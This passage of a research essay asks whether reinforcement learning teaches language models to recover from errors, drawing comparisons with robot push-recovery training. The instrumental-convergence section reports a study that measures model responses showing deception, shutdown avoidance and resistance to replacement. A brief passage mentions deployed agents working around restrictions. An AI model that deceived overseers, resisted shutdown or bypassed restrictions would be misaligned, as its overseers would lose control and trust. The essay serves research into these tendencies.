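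Training the same robot with and without the shoves would show most directly how much they contribute. Published ablations are similar but usually remove something else. In *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021), a policy trained without variation in friction, ground stiffness and the play in the motors' gears walked stably at first on the physical robot, but became more likely to fail as the movement went on. *Around the World* (2026) reports a test in which a small four-legged robot had to recover after being dropped in a random orientation. Training on a narrower set of drops raised the average recovery time from 6.9 to 9.7 seconds. The test stopped counting at 10 seconds, so the policy trained on the narrower set often barely recovered or did not recover at all, though each version was trained only once.

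The simple walking policies from the previous section are perhaps the best evidence that practice in being off balance is what matters, because they learned to withstand pushes by training from varied starting positions, with no pushes. Shoves are one convenient way to provide that practice. *ReLoco* (2026) combines varied starting positions with shoves for a humanoid. Half of its training episodes begin with the robot somewhere between lying down and standing nearly upright, and the simulator changes the robot's forward speed by as much as 5 metres per second, enough to knock it over.

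### Estimating what the sensors don't measure

A policy trained across many simulators must handle conditions that it can't observe directly. It can learn a compromise that works tolerably in all of them, or learn to infer which conditions it is in. Suppose a robot pushes off with a force that normally accelerates its body at 2 metres per second squared, but measures only 1.6. If nothing else has changed, its body is 25 per cent heavier than usual, and its next push should be stronger.

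In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a controller for the four-legged A1 robot on this principle. A base policy chooses the actions, while an adaptation module uses the robot's recent motion to estimate hidden conditions such as payload and terrain. They trained the controller entirely in simulation, and the real robot then walked on rocks, sand, stairs and slippery ground without further training.

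*FR-Net* (Lu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a module to train four-legged robots to get up after a fall. A network takes the last five sets of measurements and estimates four masses and the probability that each of 13 body parts is touching something. The simulator provides the true values, so the network can learn by ordinary supervised training. The policy receives the current measurements, these estimates, and 16 other numbers that summarize the recent motion.

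Unlike a reflex, which always gives the same response to the same momentary input, these controllers can respond differently to identical readings if the preceding motion suggests a heavier load. Their estimates represent the robot's present condition, not the goal it is moving towards. *FR-Net* also learns to predict the next set of measurements, but only to improve its summary of the motion. It doesn't use the predictions to compare actions, so it lacks part of what the representational sense of goal-directedness requires.

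A policy can also appear to adapt without making such an estimate. The robot that carried 5 kilograms stiffened its legs under the load and relaxed them when someone removed the load. Its policy received no history beyond its own previous action. A heavy load changes the posture of the joints, and responding to that change may have been enough.

### What varies when a language model trains

On paper, R1-Zero's training maximizes a similar average:

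J(π) = E[R(q, y)], with q drawn from a set of questions and y a response that the policy writes.

The question q takes the place of the simulator setting ξ. The question specifies the task and is visible to the model from the start, whereas a setting such as friction is hidden from the robot and changes the effect of its actions. However much the questions vary, the only disturbances in a mathematical response are the model's own mistakes, which differ between sampled responses.

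Agentic training allows more variety because developers can change the tools, databases and software repositories the model works with. They can also generate whole environments automatically. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, had language models create sets of tools with matching databases, choose a chain of tool calls and write a customer request that required it. Reinforcement learning in these environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a separate test of retail customer service from 35.3 to 46.5 per cent.

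This variety is more like ANYmal's different terrains than the shoves it receives. The model trains on many databases, but with each one the tools work and the simulated customer is clear and helpful. *PALADIN* (2025) likewise argues that training for tool-using models in general doesn't deliberately expose them to tools that time out, return garbled output or fail without warning. Several groups have since begun to include such failures in training.

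### Training with failing tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues added disturbances to the environments they had generated. Simulated customers became vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant details, and tools returned errors or incomplete and misleading results. The model attempted each task 64 times, with disturbances in at most half of the attempts. The training code made the disturbances harder and more frequent only when the success rate on disturbed attempts came within 5 percentage points of the rate on undisturbed ones.

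They also calculated advantages separately for clean and disturbed attempts. If 60 per cent of clean attempts succeed and 20 per cent of disturbed ones do, a joint average of 40 per cent would make a typical disturbed attempt look bad merely because a tool had failed. Separate averages reward a model for doing well under the conditions it met.

The next table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate, in per cent, on tests of food delivery.

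| Training | Clean test | Disturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| Reinforcement learning without disturbances | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| With disturbances, introduced gradually | 22.25 | 21.50 |
| With disturbances of fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| With disturbances in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |

Training without disturbances raised the model's score on the disturbed test, mainly by making it better at the task. The model kept 85 per cent of its clean score when disturbed before this training and 75 per cent afterwards, though the share rose in some of the study's six domains and fell in others. After training with disturbances, it kept 97 per cent, and the share was higher than after clean training in all six domains. The test tasks were new to the model, but many of the disturbances were of the same general kinds as in training, so the result resembles a robot recovering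 from familiar shoves on unfamiliar ground.

The failure in the table's last row has no obvious counterpart in the robot runs. Wu and colleagues saw a milder version when they made tools fail at random while training their 3-billion-parameter travel planner. Low failure rates made little difference, but 10 per cent slowed learning and lowered the final results. With about nine tool calls per plan, a 10 per cent rate disrupts roughly six plans in ten. A plan that fails because of a broken tool may earn little reward, and when few plans succeed, the model has little to learn from. ANYmal still receives its dense reward after a shove, so its engineers can disturb it often without cutting off the training signal.

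### Errors that were missing from training

A stricter test uses kinds of disturbances that were absent from training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explicitly borrowed domain randomization from robotics in *AgentRobustBench*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose a tool and fill in its parameters, using examples with typing errors in the request, duplicate tools or misleading tool names. In the test, the model's first tool call always failed, for example with a timeout or a server error, and the model had to respond. Its training had included none of these failures.

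The percentages below follow from the published scores and gaps.

| Version of the model | Correct without disturbances | Correct after a failed first call |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Supervised training on clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed examples | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that training on disturbed examples closed about 27 per cent of the gap left by clean reinforcement learning. That is real transfer to a new kind of error, but the gain is smaller relative to the original model. Clean reinforcement learning had lowered the score after a failed call by about 5 points, so roughly half of the 9-point improvement only recovered that loss. The same clean recipe also lowered this score in two other small models, by 4 points and 1 point, while other recipes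 had mixed effects.

This counts somewhat against the claim that reinforcement learning by itself teaches recovery, but the model had very little chance to learn recovery under the clean recipe. The training examples were static, so no software ran the model's calls and returned errors. The model sampled its own answers, as on-policy training requires, but it never had to continue from their consequences. The comparison with supervised training supports the argument more, because imitating clean examples almost eliminated recovery while reinforcement learning preserved most of it.

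The disturbed examples made the model more persistent. It made no second call in 240 of 1,194 tests, down from 380. Successes rose by 106 and wrong calls by 34. But the test gave full credit for calling the correct tool again, even after an access-denied message. A model could therefore do well by trying again, which is a narrower ability than reaching the same end by different means.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated these abilities. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks in which 40 per cent of ordinary tool calls failed or returned corrupted data. In some tasks a retry was enough, because the software never disturbed the same tool more than twice in a row. In others, one tool stayed blocked and the model had to find an equivalent. A third set was impossible, and the model was supposed to stop and hand the case over. The reward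 fell to zero if the model made the same call four or more times.

On 402 new retail tasks, this training raised the success rate under disturbances from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent. When the model had extra tools to switch to, training raised the rate from 31.9 to 38.8 per cent without lowering performance on clean tasks. The gains were only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of tool use. These figures come from a single training run.

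Reinforcement learning without disturbances did not improve performance when tools failed. This is weak evidence, because the training did not help on clean tasks either and may have had little effect.

Telling the model how to recover from failures worked better than training it. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave it notes listing alternative tools, rules for retrying and estimates of how often each kind of failure could be overcome, which they updated after every task. The notes alone raised the success rate from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent. Like a robot's adaptation module, they summarize past experience to help the policy judge a condition it can't see. The model also needed the notes during training, because its unaided attempts contained too few successful recoveries to reinforce.

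### Which premises depend on the disturbances

Premise 1 is still true when a run includes tools or text that respond to the policy's own errors. But much of the robots' practice came from added shoves or unusual starting positions, so their recovery from hard pushes can't show how much a policy would learn from its own errors alone.

Language models may need less help of this kind, because they still make mistakes on difficult problems late in training, and those mistakes stay in the context. But a model won't learn from its own algebra errors what to do when a server goes down or a customer changes the request. Developers have to add those disturbances to the training environment.

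Premise 4 holds only if language-model training shares whatever enabled the robots to recover, so its strength depends on the training recipe. It is weak for the many published recipes in which the only errors are the model's own. It is stronger for recipes with deliberately unreliable tools and users, where reinforcement learning improved recovery on new tasks. Even there, the improvement was smaller when the domain changed, and only Zhou and colleagues tested a kind of failure that was absent from training. The robots' success supports predictions about models trained against a wide range of disturbances more than predictions about reinforcement learning in general.

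## Recovery from errors in language models

Evidence from robots would matter less if experiments on language models could show directly whether reinforcement learning teaches them to recover from errors. Researchers have published many relevant experiments since 2025. These experiments test language models themselves, but it is harder to say what counts as a disturbance for a language model than for a robot, which can be physically pushed.

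An engineer who shoves a robot chooses the moment and the force, and the robot's task stays the same. The closest equivalent for a language model is a wrong step that a researcher inserts into the model's reasoning before letting it continue. A model can also make its own mistake, like a robot that trips over its own feet, and then have to correct it. Or the model may reason correctly but find its first approach blocked by the environment, as tall boxes did to the robot ANYmal. A model that recovers well from one of these problems may recover badly from another.

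Different measures of recovery can also easily disagree. Suppose a pretrained model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems, or 20 per cent after a planted error, and reinforcement learning raises these figures to 80 and 48 per cent. The trained model loses more points to the error (32 instead of 20) but keeps a larger share of its score without the error (60 per cent instead of 50). Showing that reinforcement learning improved recovery requires all four numbers from the same model, and few studies provide them.

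### A wrong step planted in the reasoning

The experiment most like a push test is in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). They chose 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine reasoning models could solve, and cut off each model's own correct solution at one of five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through. In some versions they then added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. In others they replaced the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of a chain of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The same model then finished the solution eight times, and it passed if at least five answers were right.

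The models passed nearly every time under most conditions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones. When von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps in a row, with the model's own reasoning in between, the two strongest models still got over 99 per cent of the answers right. A wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9 to 32 per cent in eight of the nine models, while the irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by at least 53 per cent in all nine.

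This looks like push recovery, but the test was fairly easy. The models could all solve the problems, and everything before the planted step was correct. Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been right. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. (The answer is 64, because 564 = 576 − 12.) The paper's example of a wrong step is that the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem. The example of a false fact is false, though, and the models recovered from false facts about as well as from wrong steps.

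In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They replaced the beginning of a model's reasoning with text from elsewhere, such as a weaker model's complete solution with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell with every kind of planted text, by up to 92 per cent of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped with the wrong solutions, but accuracy still reached at most about half its undisturbed level.

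Both studies tested models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, including some of the same sizes, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The disturbances were very different. A model with one bad step after a page of sound reasoning can return to that reasoning, while a model that starts from a finished wrong solution has only the question. The iCub humanoid likewise withstood harder pushes from some directions than from others, and those results don't contradict each other.

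Yang and colleagues also found that larger models recovered less often than smaller ones when the researchers planted the first tenth of a line of reasoning about a different question. This has no obvious parallel in the robots. The largest R1-derived model could identify such text as irrelevant almost perfectly when asked, yet it often continued that line of reasoning when the text appeared in its own. Its failures also show that words like "wait" are a poor measure of recovery. In 29 of the 30 that the researchers read, the model stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked a detail of the irrelevant problem and didn't notice that it was solving the wrong one.

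Expressions of doubt still sometimes help. Von Recum and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often just after a disturbance. When the researchers had another model reword the reasoning without changing its content, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell. Adding "Wait" after a planted disturbance improved results on logic problems by up to 20.5 points when the disturbance was an early irrelevant thought, but by less than 1 point when it was a wrong step. The models already handled most wrong steps without being prompted.

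### Recovery without reinforcement learning

The distilled models learned to recover from errors just by imitating text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning produced the recoveries. Unlike Ross's kart recordings, R1's written solutions contain many recoveries, some of which may have come from R1's own reinforcement learning.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length. He gave each model the same mistake in two ways, either as part of the user's message or as the beginning of the model's own answer. He then calculated a "blind spot":

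1 − (success when the mistake is the model's) / (success when it is the user's).

If a model fixes 80 per cent of the user's mistakes and 28 per cent of identical mistakes in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65 per cent. The average across 14 models was 64.5 per cent. The models could often correct a mistake but didn't when it appeared to be their own. A walking robot doesn't have this problem because its policy detects that the body is tilting but not why, so it responds the same way to a shove and a bad step.

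Tsui traced the blind spot to the examples that developers use for supervised training. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of text from reasoning models, it contained 30 and 170, although the raw counts exaggerate the difference because reasoning models write far longer texts. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. Appending "Wait" to the model's mistake, without further training, reduced it by 89 per cent, so the model must already have had the ability to correct itself.

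*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested how early language models become able to correct errors. It used 40 copies of OLMo-2, an openly published language model, saved at different points in pretraining. The copies had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning. Each was given six sets of problems, and each problem included a faulty solution followed by "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 combinations of copy and problem set, the model corrected at least one planted error. That is a very low bar, since one of the sets contained over 8,000 items. A more informative result is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76. Models also corrected some errors without the "Wait,", and did so more often as pretraining went on.

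So premise 4's conclusion has to be about degree. Pretrained models recover from some planted errors, and reasoning models recover from many more when the error is small. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) hints that the additional training doesn't always help with recovery itself. It planted a wrong first step in difficult mathematical problems. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected, but some trained models' scores fell more than their base model's did, even though they were much better at the undisturbed questions. Since they started from a higher score, the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that they had become worse at recovering.

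Von Recum and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-30B, which comes closer to holding the model fixed. One version reasons at length before answering and the other doesn't. Both had to find the first mistake in a written argument. In word-sorting problems, the reasoning version found 50.8 per cent of the mistakes and the other found 2.8 per cent. In multistep arithmetic, the scores were 76.4 and 76.0 per cent. Outcome reward is not the only difference between the versions, since they also differ in how much they write before answering, and finding a mistake is only part of recovering from it.

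### Repairing its own failed attempt

A planted error is usually one the model wouldn't have made. The model's own errors are harder for it to catch because they come from gaps in the knowledge it would need to notice them.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero learned to go back over its work during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes this "aha moment" as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether the ability was new by giving 500 problems from the MATH collection to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero did this more often, which fits the view that reinforcement learning makes existing behaviors more frequent.

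R1-Zero's responses were not necessarily more accurate when they included self-reflection. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect most on the problems it is least likely to solve. For example, a model might get 90 per cent of easy problems right without checking, but always check its answers to hard ones, which raises its success rate on them from 30 to 50 per cent. Its checked answers would then be right far less often than its unchecked ones, even though checking helps. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to stop the model from checking on some attempts at the same problem.

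*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested whether teaching models certain reasoning habits before reinforcement learning helps them improve during it. The models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 4 and 3 and a target of 97, a player who starts with 25 + 4 has to recognize that this cannot reach 97, go back and try 25 × 4 − 3. Backtracking like this and verifying intermediate results were the habits that mattered most. Some models initially lacked them, but after a small amount of fine-tuning on these habits, reinforcement learning improved the models' play significantly. The paper concludes that the habits help cause the improvement, as we would expect if outcome reward can strengthen only recoveries that a model already makes.

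More practice at correction does not always make a model better at it. *First Try Matters* (2025) collected two solutions by Qwen3-8B to each of about 6,000 problems, one in which the model corrected a wrong answer while reflecting and one in which its first answer was right and it only confirmed it. The researchers fine-tuned two other models on mixtures in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the solutions contained corrections. Training on corrections was no more beneficial than training on confirmations. In a related experiment, training on solutions with more reflection mainly improved the model's first answer and did little for its ability to fix a wrong one.

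This seems to conflict with Tsui's result that a few thousand corrected mistakes removed most of the blind spot, but that result came from planted mistakes, which the models could often fix once something prompted them to look. Tsui also collected natural mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them to the models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the ability to catch the rest, in which case more willingness to reconsider would not help.

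Essential AI found a similar difference in pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2. The models corrected at least one of their own errors in 154 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, compared with 231 for planted errors. The test was severe because it included only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. As pretraining went on, the models became steadily better at pointing out errors, but on most problem sets they improved much less consistently at correcting them.

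Planted errors probably make language models look better at recovery than they are in ordinary use, because a planted arithmetic slip is often easier to recover from than the mistakes a model makes unaided. Shoving a robot to test it might make it look worse at recovery than it is, since an engineer's shove can be harder to recover from than anything the robot would do to itself.

### When the first route fails

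An agent that finds a door locked shows more about its goal if it looks for another door than if it only rattles the handle. The earlier experiments with broken tools partly separated these two responses. They also included the most direct comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning on one model. In that comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved most of the model's ability to recover, while imitation almost eliminated it.

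*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 toy blocks. The tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. The models' ranking by how readily they rebuilt mostly matched their ranking on the study's main measure of goal-directedness, except for the Gemini models. Rebuilding shows persistence, but it doesn't require the model to find a new method, because the old one still works.

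Another of their tasks is closer to repeated shoves. The model had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, but 20 per cent of its actions were replaced with random ones. It might try to put block A on block B and pick up block C instead. One status message in five also contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A ten-action plan has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding random actions, so the model nearly always has something to correct. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their plans about as well as they did when building towers was the whole task. The researchers didn't run a version of this task without the random actions, so we can't say how much the disturbances reduced performance.

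Accounts of deployed agents working around restrictions in ways their developers didn't intend are closer to what people worry about, but they don't show which stage of training was responsible. A deployed agent has gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and its behavior also depends on its instructions and tools. Any of these could explain why it persisted despite the restriction. A developer could narrow down the cause by testing earlier checkpoints of the same model in the same situation.

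### How much of its ability a model uses

If a model fails to build the best tower, it may lack the skill or may not be making full use of it. Everitt and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They define the goal-directedness of a model as

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of what it can do scores 1, even if it can't do very much.

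In one task, the model had to pick the two tallest blocks from a set and stack them. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 per cent per measurement. Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate a block's height, to find out how accurate it could be. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it estimated every block's height that accurately. If the simulated tower is 17.4 centimetres tall and the model's tower is 16.8, its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

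Most of the eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 1, usually because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Nine measurements of a 9-centimetre block would have reduced the typical error from 0.9 to 0.3 centimetres. This example shows that a written plan is not proof that a model will act on it.

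This measure removes much of the influence of ability, and therefore of model size. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its potential. The models' order was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something real. But the eight models differ in pretraining data and in every later stage of training. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, on which outcome reward would have had the most influence, but left them out because these models kept inventing the environment's replies. So we can't tell from their results whether outcome reward makes a model more goal-directed.

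The score also describes only behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its network's internal activity. The agent coped well with changes to its environment that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. Harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected it more. The paper also uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read information about the goal from the internal activity. A successful probe is better evidence of a representation than anything in the push-recovery studies, but it wouldn't establish goal-directedness in the representational sense, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use to choose its actions. To establish that, researchers would need to alter the represented goal and see whether the agent's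 actions change to match.

### Instrumental goals over one training run

Staying switched on, gaining resources or avoiding supervision can help an agent achieve almost any other goal. Philosophers and AI researchers call the tendency to seek such things instrumental convergence, and it is the main reason people worry about goal-directed AI systems. He et al. (2025) created InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue such goals. Comparing finished models is a poor way to find out, because they differ in size and data as well as training method.

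Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 successive checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had trained it first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In one prompt, the model manages a three-person project, a team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed deception, avoidance of shutdown or similar behaviour, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the responses again as a check.

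| Stage of training | Responses flagged, out of 76 | Rate | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After worked examples | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise in flagged responses early in reinforcement learning, followed by a fall. The evidence for the fall is convincing. Compared with the model trained only on worked examples, the final model lost 13 flagged responses and gained 3, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The share of flagged responses also fell in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

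The rise is much less certain. Most of it came from the preference pairs, before outcome reward was introduced. Step 200 had only six more flagged responses than the start of reinforcement learning, and the rates at steps 175 and 275 were 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. The two judges also disagreed about 34 of the 76 responses at the peak. Comparing the start of reinforcement learning with its end is the fairer test of outcome reward, and over that period flagged responses fell from 29 to 9.

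This is the closest test so far to one that isolates outcome reward. Model size, pretraining and prompts stayed fixed, and the wording of the prompts explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Some other explanations remain possible, though. The researchers limited responses to a length of 1,024, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers. If later copies reasoned for longer, more of their responses might have ended before stating an intended action. The study also had no control trained for the same time to imitate correct solutions, and the researchers didn't test the model before its supervised training, so the study can't compare reinforcement learning with pretraining.

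More importantly, the test measures whether a model uses particular means, not how persistently it pursues a goal. Someone could become much more determined to finish a proof without becoming more inclined to deceive their boss. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics give a model little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, and that training may concentrate its behaviour on what the reward favours. Their result is evidence against the claim that outcome reward makes models seek power more or less automatically, but it is little evidence about whether such models have become more goal-directed in the behavioural sense.

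### Better systems, weaker controls

The robot experiments make it much easier to say what caused the behaviour, though they don't study language models. ANYmal's controller started as an untrained network, so its recoveries must come from training, and engineers can change one reward term or strengthen the push step by step to see what difference it makes.

Language-model researchers have only rough equivalents of the pushes used to test legged robots. They can insert one wrong step or five into a model's reasoning, or the first tenth of an irrelevant thought or all of it, but the same text may disrupt one model slightly and another severely. The bigger problem is that the final model's recovery rate includes any ability to recover that it already had after pretraining.

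Essential AI's study of OLMo tracked recovery from errors only through pretraining. Alparslan and colleagues studied a later generation of OLMo, starting after supervised training, but did not measure recovery. A single study could take two copies of one pretrained model and train them on the same problems, one by outcome reward and the other by imitation, until both solve equally many problems without interference. It could then plant errors, give each copy its own failed attempts to continue from, and block its usual tools. If the copy trained by outcome reward recovered more often and in more ways, that would be stronger evidence for the conclusion about language models than further examples of robots keeping their balance.
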